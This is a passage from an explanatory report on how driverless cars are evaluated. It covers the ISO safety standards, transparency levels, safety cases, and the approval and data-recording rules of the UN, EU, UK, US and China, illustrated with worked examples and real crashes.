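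Transferability could be circular, because the ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must build the backup. If they lower the ASIL because a backup exists, they may build a less reliable backup. Predictability helps a driver following a robotaxi, but it wouldn't have helped the girl in Santa Monica, who ran out from behind a queue of vehicles. An evaluator who gave the car credit for predictability in that case would be assuming that she would look before running out.

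Neither proposal changes what ISO 26262 leaves out. The draft third edition, which ISO has put to a ballot, still excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. A flawless fault analysis could therefore have missed the problems in Uber's software that led to the Tempe crash.

### ISO 21448: low sun on a camera

ISO 21448 covers the hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Its scope (ISO, 2022) includes gaps in the specification, such as having no rule for a person crossing mid-block, and components that perform too poorly, such as a camera that can't cope with glare.

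The standard divides scenarios into four areas according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Here is an invented example of each for a car with a camera.

| Area | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | The sun is high, and tests show that the car detects pedestrians at 60 metres |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Low sun shines into the camera and cuts that distance to 20 metres |
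| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Low sun reflecting off a wet road also hides pedestrians, but nobody has tested it |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Low sun reflects off a glass building and does no harm, but nobody has tested it |

The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. The evaluator starts with what the car is supposed to do and where. If its ODD includes driving west at sunset, they ask what mistakes low sun could cause and how badly someone could be hurt.

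Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s, takes half a second to respond and brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres to stop. If low sun prevents it from detecting a pedestrian until they are 20 metres away, it will still be doing 10 m/s when it hits them. Low sun is therefore a triggering condition, and the scenario belongs in area 2.

The developer could now add a lidar, fit a camera that copes better with bright light, or remove west-facing roads at sunset from the ODD. It could also make the car slow to 11 m/s whenever it detects glare, which cuts the stopping distance to 17.6 metres. After the change, engineers repeat the test with different sun angles, clothing and road surfaces. If the car stops in time in every test, they can move those scenarios to area 1.

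But the fix can create another hazard. If the software mistakes a white lorry for glare on a motorway, the car may slow down suddenly in front of fast traffic. That scenario goes into area 2, and the analysis starts again.

Area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, is harder to shrink because nobody can list them in advance. Engineers look for them through long drives on public roads, randomised simulations and tests of unusual combinations of known conditions, such as low sun and rain. Each hazardous scenario they find moves to area 2, the known hazardous scenarios, where they can address it.

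Developers can't measure area 3 directly, but they can estimate how often the car encounters scenarios in it. If test cars cover 3 million typical miles without meeting a new hazardous scenario, the 3/*n* rule puts the rate below one per million miles with 95% confidence. This works only if someone would have noticed every such scenario, which is unlikely for cases like the hidden pedestrian.

The final steps in the contents list published by ISO (2022) are to evaluate the remaining risk, recommend whether to release the system, and monitor it for problems once it is on the road. If a new problem appears then, the process starts again.

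Identifying a previously unknown scenario doesn't by itself make anyone safer. Uber knew that people in Tempe crossed mid-block and relied on its operators to deal with it. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so an evaluator should have asked what would happen if an operator stopped watching the road.

The standard also covers remote assistance that can affect the car's decisions and lead to a hazard. In Waymo's school bus incident in January 2026, for example, a remote worker wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals. An evaluator could treat a wrong answer as a triggering condition and test whether the car still passes a bus when the car's cameras show an extended stop arm.

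Although ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 have different scopes, *Risk Management Core* (2023) found that ISO 21448's clause on evaluating risk mostly refers back to ISO 26262. Someone using ISO 21448 to evaluate a driverless car can therefore face the same problem with controllability.

### ISO 34502 and its companions

ISO 21448 requires tests of known and unknown scenarios. Evaluators also need a way to organise thousands of these scenarios, which the ISO 34500 series provides. ISO 34501 defines the vocabulary discussed earlier. *New ISO Standard regarding ODD specification*, by the European automated driving partnership CCAM, describes ISO 34503 as a common way to specify an ODD. ISO 34504 uses tags to sort scenarios, according to ISO (2024). ISO 34505 covers how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases.

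The table applies the series to a car cutting in on a motorway at sunset.

| Standard | Purpose | What the evaluator writes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 34503 (2023) | Specify the ODD | Motorways in daylight, dry or wet, up to 30 m/s |
| ISO 34504 (2024) | Tag scenarios | Cut-in, low sun, wet road |
| ISO 34502 (2022) | Derive, run and evaluate tests | Gaps from 5 to 60 metres, sun from 0 to 20 degrees above the horizon |
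| ISO 34505 (2025) | Write test cases | A 24-metre gap and sun at 5 degrees, run on a test track, with no collision expected |

ISO 34502 is the central standard in the series. According to the contents list in ISO (2022), the evaluator first sets the test objectives, defines the relevant range of scenarios and identifies the critical ones. They then choose enough scenarios to cover the range, give them exact values and assign each to a suitable test platform, such as a simulator or track. Finally, they run the tests and evaluate the results.

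Separate annexes cover critical scenarios caused by traffic, perception and vehicle control. In the sunset example, the causes would be the cut-in, the glare and a wet road that lengthens braking. The perception annex is about 21 pages long, while the traffic annex is six and the vehicle control annex is four. An evaluator who followed the annexes would therefore spend a lot of effort on perception errors, which the Autoware tests at Mcity left out.

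Other annexes cover how to check simulators, judge whether there is enough traffic data to set the ranges, and use random tests to find critical scenarios nobody has thought of.

The series also helps evaluators choose between tests. The criteria in ISO 34505 include how frequent, critical and complex a scenario is (ISO, 2025). These criteria can conflict. A cut-in with a comfortable gap is common but not very critical, while a motorcycle sliding across three lanes is rare but highly critical. Running only the most critical scenarios would inflate the crash rate, as discussed earlier, unless the evaluator weighted the results.

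The main limitation of ISO 34502 is that it applies only to limited-access highways; it also leaves out misuse and the interface between people and the car (ISO, 2022). Neither the Tempe crash nor the Santa Monica collision happened on such a highway. An evaluator can still use the method for city streets, but has to allow for pedestrians, parked vans, school buses and many more ways for paths to cross.

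### ISO/PAS 8800: machine learning

A neural network can pass the tests in a scenario catalogue and still have learned the wrong thing from its data. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for how developers specify, train, test and monitor AI components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how to use it with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers first decide which parts of the system ISO 26262 still covers, such as the computer and its ordinary software, and use ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI parts. If the system relies on complex sensors, they also need ISO 21448.

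Developers also have to turn a goal for the whole car into requirements for the AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what the specification recommends they use for this, including the safety requirements assigned to the AI, a definition of its possible inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses discovered in operation.

For the camera, the goal of not hitting pedestrians could become a requirement to detect them at 40 metres, including when the sun is low. It matters how the inputs are defined because an average can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose 1% of the test images have low sun. If the network misses half the pedestrians in those images and 0.5% in the rest, it still detects 99% overall.

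To catch this, the developer should set a separate requirement for low sun and collect enough data to test it. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 in low sun takes 3,000 examples without a miss. The examples have to be separate encounters, because 3,000 frames of the same person crossing the same road are close to a single example.

ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning in general and not on the details of methods such as deep neural networks (ISO, 2024). It doesn't prescribe tests for particular kinds of network, so developers have to choose and justify their own metrics and thresholds.

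The standards fit driving models built on large language models less well. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) found that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are currently incomplete for these models. One gap is value alignment, or getting a model to act as people intend, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers in only a few short sections. A carmaker that builds on another company's model may also be unable to examine how that company trained it. The carmaker can add checks around the model, but these don't provide the same evidence as knowing what the model learned.

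### ISO/TS 5083: the whole system

A car with a good camera network, reliable brakes and a long list of passed tests can still be unsafe if nobody has checked how its parts work together. ISO/TS 5083 brings together the safety evidence for a complete Level 3 or Level 4 automated driving system (ADS). Its contents list covers defining what the ADS does, then designing, testing and operating it (ISO, 2025). The result is a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its use.

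The document also covers changes after release and matters outside the car, including training for users, instructions for first responders and the organisation of a robotaxi service. Waymo's school bus problem began with a software update and later involved remote staff, so a review of the car's original design could have missed both causes.

A developer using ISO/TS 5083 has to define risk acceptance criteria, which state how much risk is acceptable. The annexes give examples of numerical criteria, but the developer has to choose one. For example, it might choose a limit of 0.02 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about a tenth of the human rate in Waymo's comparison. To show from road driving alone that its cars meet this limit, the developer would need 150 million miles without such a crash. It would therefore need other evidence before release and could use road data later to check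 its estimate.

ISO (2025) exempts any ADS that was already operating or under development when the specification came out in April 2025. A regulator that wants the same evidence for those systems has to ask for it separately.

### What the standards require of explanations

These five ISO documents mainly require traceable development, meaning a record that links each hazard to a requirement, a design choice and a test. None of their scopes includes a duty to explain an individual driving decision. ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest, because developers can base their safety argument on properties of the AI, such as explainability.

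In the low-sun example, an evaluator could trace the car's 11 m/s limit to the test in which the camera failed, and find out who approved the fix. But if the car slows down one afternoon for no obvious reason, the evaluator needs an explanation of that decision, because the record of tests and approvals won't show whether the car detected glare, misread a shadow or made some other mistake.

Investigators of the Tempe crash could see from the car's log how the software had misjudged Herzberg's path. To learn why Uber had released the software with that weakness, they had to rely on the company's development records and staff.

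IEEE 7001, published in 2021, defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. A system can have a high level for one group and a low level for another. These are the levels for users, with examples for a robotaxi.

| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The car brakes without comment |
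| 1 | Information about how the system behaves | A guide explains that the car slows in low sun |
| 2 | Interactive training | The passenger practises stopping a simulated ride |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system just did | "I braked because someone stepped off the kerb" |
| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation | The passenger asks what happens if an ambulance approaches |
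| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to the user and situation | The car comments on its driving and gives more detail to a nervous passenger |

A higher level isn't necessarily safer. The research on timing found that constant explanations can overload a driver who shares control, and a Level 5 commentary would not have helped Herzberg, who was a pedestrian.

The standard defines transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of an action and meaningful to the person receiving it, so fluent text unrelated to the driving shouldn't count. A developer can't prove that the text is relevant to those causes by showing that the car produces it on request, since ORION could do that too. Before awarding a level, an evaluator should run the text-replacement and object-removal tests described earlier.

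### Process, pass marks and end-to-end models

One criticism of these standards is that a company can follow every step and still produce a car that drives badly. ISO partly accepts this in its description of ISO 26262, where it says that some requirements are technical, while others concern the development process and are meant to demonstrate an organisation's capability.

There is a good case for requiring a disciplined engineering process to control rare faults. For random hardware failures at ASIL D, ISO 26262 suggests a target of fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Showing that by testing would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving for one car. Engineers therefore have to calculate the rate from what they know about the components, and a disciplined process makes the calculation more believable.

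The defence is weaker for driving decisions, because testers can run thousands of cut-ins in a simulator overnight and count the crashes. The newer documents include more of this kind of measurement. HORIBA MIRA, an engineering consultancy that led the British delegation working on ISO/TS 5083, stresses in *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed* that the guidance covers verification, validation and the period after deployment as well as design. One of its examples validates a system by calculating collision rates.

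Another objection is that the standards set no overall pass mark for driving. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes ISO 26262's definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which depends on "valid societal moral concepts". Evaluators could honestly disagree about what those concepts allow.

The same paper points out that the industry usually checks that no individual hazard creates an unreasonable risk. Small risks can still add up. If a car has 500 hazards and each injures someone once every 100 million miles, together they will injure five people per million miles, which is more than the 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's human benchmark.

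ISO/TS 5083 partly addresses this by requiring developers to state a criterion for the whole system. It lets them set the threshold, which is reasonable in an international document because a slow shuttle and a motorway truck pose different risks. But a developer that sets its own threshold has an incentive to choose one it can meet, so outsiders should be able to see the threshold and when the developer chose it. BSI lists a proposed ISO report on methods and metrics for evaluating AI safety in road vehicles, which could at least make developers' figures easier to compare.

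End-to-end models are the hardest to assess against these standards. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) argues that conventional functional safety standards have failed to address the distinctive features of machine learning. Under ISO 26262, engineers divide a safety goal into requirements for separate parts. In a modular car, they can require the perception module to detect a pedestrian at 40 metres. An end-to-end network may have no separate pedestrian-detection output to test.

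People who use the newer documents reply that developers can adapt the process. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to an AI that estimates a car battery's remaining charge. This shows that the two can work together, but the estimate can be checked against one true value, whereas a driver approaching a cyclist may have several good options. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* derives safety requirements for a driving feature, but only as a proof of concept.

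For an end-to-end car, the evaluator can write requirements for the car's behaviour without referring to its internal parts. For example, the car must stop before it reaches a pedestrian on a crosswalk, from any speed it drives at and with the sun at any angle in its ODD. Testers can check this without knowing how the network represents a pedestrian. But when the car fails, engineers will have more trouble finding out why, and they will have to repeat far more of the tests after retraining, because retraining the network to handle glare can also change how it drives at night.

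## Safety cases and the laws that call for them

After retraining a network, a developer must decide which earlier test results still apply, and people outside the company may want to know why. A safety case sets out that reasoning in writing for a particular use of the product in a specified environment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

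A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. "The car stops for pedestrians in low sun" is a claim, and 3,000 track tests are evidence. The argument explains why low sun on the track resembles low sun on the road, and it is the easiest part to leave out. Without an argument, the 50,000 trips Uber's cars had made on the Tempe route could be mistaken for evidence that they were safe around someone crossing mid-block.

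### A safety case for parked vans

A developer who claims that a car responds safely to pedestrians emerging from behind parked vehicles must define "safely" before anyone can test the claim. It could mean that the car stops before reaching anyone who comes into view at least 10 metres ahead. A car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² can do this at up to 8.3 m/s, or about 19 mph. Under this definition, the main claim depends on four smaller ones.

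| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car passes parked vehicles at 8.3 m/s or less | Speeds in simulation and in road logs | It slows down only when there is a car ahead |
| It starts braking within half a second of a person coming into view | Track tests with its own sensors and child-sized dummies | Low sun delays it to a full second |
| It brakes at 6 m/s² or more | Brake tests on dry and wet roads | Ice or worn tyres |
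| People rarely come into view less than 10 metres ahead | Road recordings of people stepping out | A street where vans park close to the lane |

One weak row can invalidate the whole safety case. For example, if the car takes a full second to respond, it travels 8.3 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 7 m/s (16 mph).

Simulated tests can cover thousands of combinations of speed, sight line and walking pace. But they support the second row only if the car has to detect the pedestrian itself, which it did not have to do in the Autoware tests.

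Road data help mainly with the first and last rows, because they show how fast the cars pass parked vans and how far ahead people come into view.

The Santa Monica collision would challenge this safety case. The Waymo car was doing about 17 mph, within the 19 mph limit, and on these assumptions should have stopped in about 8.6 metres. So either the girl came into view within that distance, or the car did not respond or brake as well as claimed. If children near schools often appear only 4 metres ahead, the car would have to pass at about 10 mph. The developer would then need a separate claim about schools at drop-off time.

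Explanations can help test the first row. If the car's explanation is that the vans could hide a pedestrian, the tester can run the object-removal test described earlier on the vans. The safety case should use the test result as evidence, rather than the explanation alone.

Even if all four claims hold, someone could step out 1 metre ahead of the car, and it might be unable to stop in time. A complete case therefore also needs a claim about how hard the car hits people it can't avoid. The developer could compare the car's impact speed with that of a reference driver who had approached at a careful speed.

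### UL 4600 and the York method

UL 4600 is a standard for building and evaluating safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The current edition is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). It lists topics that a safety case should address, and the developer has to deal with each one or justify leaving it out. This makes it harder for the developer to overlook the risk of hidden pedestrians, but the standard sets no pass mark for driving and doesn't specify, for example, how slowly a car should pass a van.

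UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds after release. In the van example, one indicator could be the share of parked vehicles that the car passes at more than 8.3 m/s. If an update raises that share from 0.1% to 5%, the first claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, the European Commission tested two possible indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. Both scores are good, but like the other criticality metrics, neither indicator accounts for hidden pedestrians.

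In 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for making the safety case for machine-learning components, such as a network that detects pedestrians. Each of its six stages contributes evidence and part of the argument.

| Stage | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Define the component's role | A late detection delays braking and can cause a collision |
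| Set safety requirements | Detect a half-visible person within 0.2 seconds in any light within the ODD |
| Manage the data | Include children and low sun, and keep test images separate from training images |
| Train the model | Record why the team chose this network and these settings |
| Verify the model | Test it on images that the training team hasn't used |
| Deploy the model | Test it inside the car and watch for conditions missing from its training data |

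AMLAS works best when the component has an output that engineers can check, which an end-to-end car may not provide. York's later method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system.

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, published its safety case framework in 2021. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. It rests on five others: that the vehicles drive proficiently, handle faults safely, keep improving, withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and come from a trustworthy company. An outsider can use the framework to look for missing claims, but needs the test results to check whether the claims are true. Outside auditors who review how a company writes its safety case can't check this either unless they also examine those results.

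### Safer on average, or for everyone

"Acceptably safe" needs a threshold. Suppose human drivers in a city seriously injure 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians each year. Switching to self-driving cars would cut serious injuries in cars to 20 but raise those among pedestrians to 25. The total would fall from 100 to 45, but walking would become more dangerous.

The case for releasing these cars is that every year of delay leads to 55 more serious injuries. Kalra and Groves made a similar argument in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of the futures they modelled, releasing self-driving cars when they were slightly safer than average human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

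Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash, argues that a better average safety record isn't enough if risk shifts onto vulnerable people. Passengers choose to ride and benefit from the trip, but pedestrians are exposed to the extra risk without having chosen it.

The European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles applies both tests. It requires evidence that the system doesn't increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The cars in the example should therefore fail if the assessor treats pedestrians crossing the road as a separate scenario. The regulation also forbids putting the lives of people inside the car ahead of the lives of people outside.

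Checking every scenario separately is difficult, though. Suppose an ADS is exactly as safe as human drivers in 20 types of scenario, and each statistical test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding it worse. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will make this error. The result also depends on how the assessor divides up the scenarios. An assessor who groups all pedestrians together could miss a problem with children at dusk, but a separate category for those children may contain almost no data. Assessors should choose the categories before they see the results, and rely more on simulation and track tests for rare scenarios.

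Developers can often improve average safety without sacrificing pedestrians' safety. If the cars in the example passed parked vans more slowly, they might injure fewer than 20 pedestrians and still protect their passengers. Developers should make that change even if their cars have a good overall record.

The EU regulation also suggests an overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may justify a different measure. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate in 2013. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that cars meet this target from road driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars driving ten hours a day would need about five and a half years to cover those hours.

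### Who judges, and on what evidence

As of December 2026, the main legal systems divide the work of assessment very differently.

| Rules | Who judges | Main evidence | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation (expected January 2027) | National approval authority | Safety case, audit and tests | Safety-relevant data from the ADS |
| EU | National approval authority | Safety concept, audit, track and road tests | Listed events with time, place, software version and, where appropriate, a reason |
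| Britain | Secretary of State for Transport | Statutory self-driving test, guided by safety principles still in draft | Details left to later rules |
| US federal law | The manufacturer, with NHTSA checking afterwards | The manufacturer's technical data on vehicle standards | Reports of certain crashes |
| California | Department of Motor Vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission for paid rides | Permit applications and company certifications | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision |
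| China | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | National standards and tests | Driving data under the standard GB 44497 |

The UN rules that countries voted for in June 2026 come in two versions, each under a separate agreement. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such arrangement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that members of the 1998 agreement should start the process of bringing some or all of the rules into national law, but a country that decides it can't do so only has to explain why in writing.

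The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is still a draft. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the agreement's 62 parties six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, object.

Both versions require a manufacturer to show that its ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests. This suits systems that drive in very different places, but it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. A British paper submitted to the UN working group in September 2026 pointed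 out that some requirements have no instructions for assessing them.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses the careful and competent driver as a benchmark. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as that driver and for better road safety in Great Britain overall. The UK government considers this driver safer than the average driver (*Self-driving vehicle safety ambition consultation*).

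The draft principles have five themes. One is anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards, which should cover slowing down for parked vans, but explaining decisions isn't among the five. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the consultation ran until September 9 and that Parliament should receive the final principles in 2027.

At a UN session in January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

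### How the EU treats a hidden pedestrian

EU authorities review the manufacturer's documents, make spot checks, audit its safety management, and carry out or witness tests on a track and on public roads. Simulation alone isn't enough. The assessors must know ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The manufacturer can keep detailed safety analyses at its offices, where the authority may inspect them, so the public may never see them.

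The EU regulation also sets some numerical requirements. At speeds up to 60 km/h, a car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h. For a pedestrian who emerges from behind something, the car only has to slow down by at least 20 km/h before impact.

This second requirement measures only the reduction in speed, so it is harder to meet for a car that approaches slowly. A car travelling at 50 km/h could hit a hidden child at 30 km/h (about 19 mph) and still meet it. The Waymo car in Santa Monica slowed from about 17 mph and hit the girl at under 6 mph, less than a third of the first car's impact speed. To meet the requirement, it would have had to slow to about 4.6 mph.

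A separate clause of the regulation requires cars to anticipate hidden pedestrians, but it sets no numerical threshold. An assessor should use this clause to ask why the first car was driving at 50 km/h past a place where a child could emerge. A limit on impact speed would be a better numerical test, because a car could meet it by slowing down early or by braking harder.

Robotaxis in the EU still come under a scheme that limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift this limit first for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. With the braking that the original regulation assumes, a car can stop for someone who steps out 2 metres ahead only if it is doing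 13 km/h or less, so the law makes approach speed part of the test for valet parking.

### Self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, no federal authority approves a new car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can later ask the manufacturer for its evidence.

Tesla, for example, certified that its Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met all applicable standards. The company started a commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit examines the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on a judgment that some standards don't apply.

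If a standard specifies what a driver must be able to see in a mirror, one could argue that a car without mirrors fails it, or that the standard doesn't apply because there is no driver. Settling this legal question would not show whether a Cybercab brakes for a child, so Tesla could pass or fail the audit regardless of how well the car drives.

NHTSA is investigating Tesla's driving software separately. ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) describes one investigation into crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, another into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, and a third into why Tesla apparently failed to report crashes promptly. Late reports are a serious problem under self-certification because NHTSA doesn't assess the cars' driving beforehand, so it depends on information from the road to find dangerous driving.

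Advance approval wouldn't catch everything either, unless the authority also reviewed later software updates like the one behind Waymo's school bus problem.

Federal regulators may eventually ask for safety cases, but so far they are only considering voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is consulting on this guidance until July 2027 and that it could include a chapter on safety cases.

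### Recording the decision

The EU's list of events to record includes collisions, emergency manoeuvres, lane changes shortly before them, and requests to remote staff. In Tempe, a record like this would have shown the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, the operator taking over, and the collision, but not the software's changing classifications of Herzberg. The recorded times need only be accurate to within one second, so an investigator might not be able to tell how long the car waited before braking.

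The EU record must also give a reason for each event "as appropriate". This is the closest any of these recording duties comes to requiring an explanation. But "risk of collision" would be a true reason for the emergency in Tempe, and the investigator would learn almost nothing from it about why the car responded so late.

California's sensor data could be more useful, especially for an end-to-end car that has no readable classifications to record. If investigators also knew the exact software version, which EU cars must log, they could rerun it on the same scene, with and without the pedestrian or a parked van.

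This works only if the software makes the same decision again. In October 2026, Japan told the UN working group on automated driving that it is difficult to reproduce an end-to-end system's decisions and to find out why such a system caused an accident. It proposed that the group consider specific requirements for these systems, which could lead to amendments to the UN rules.
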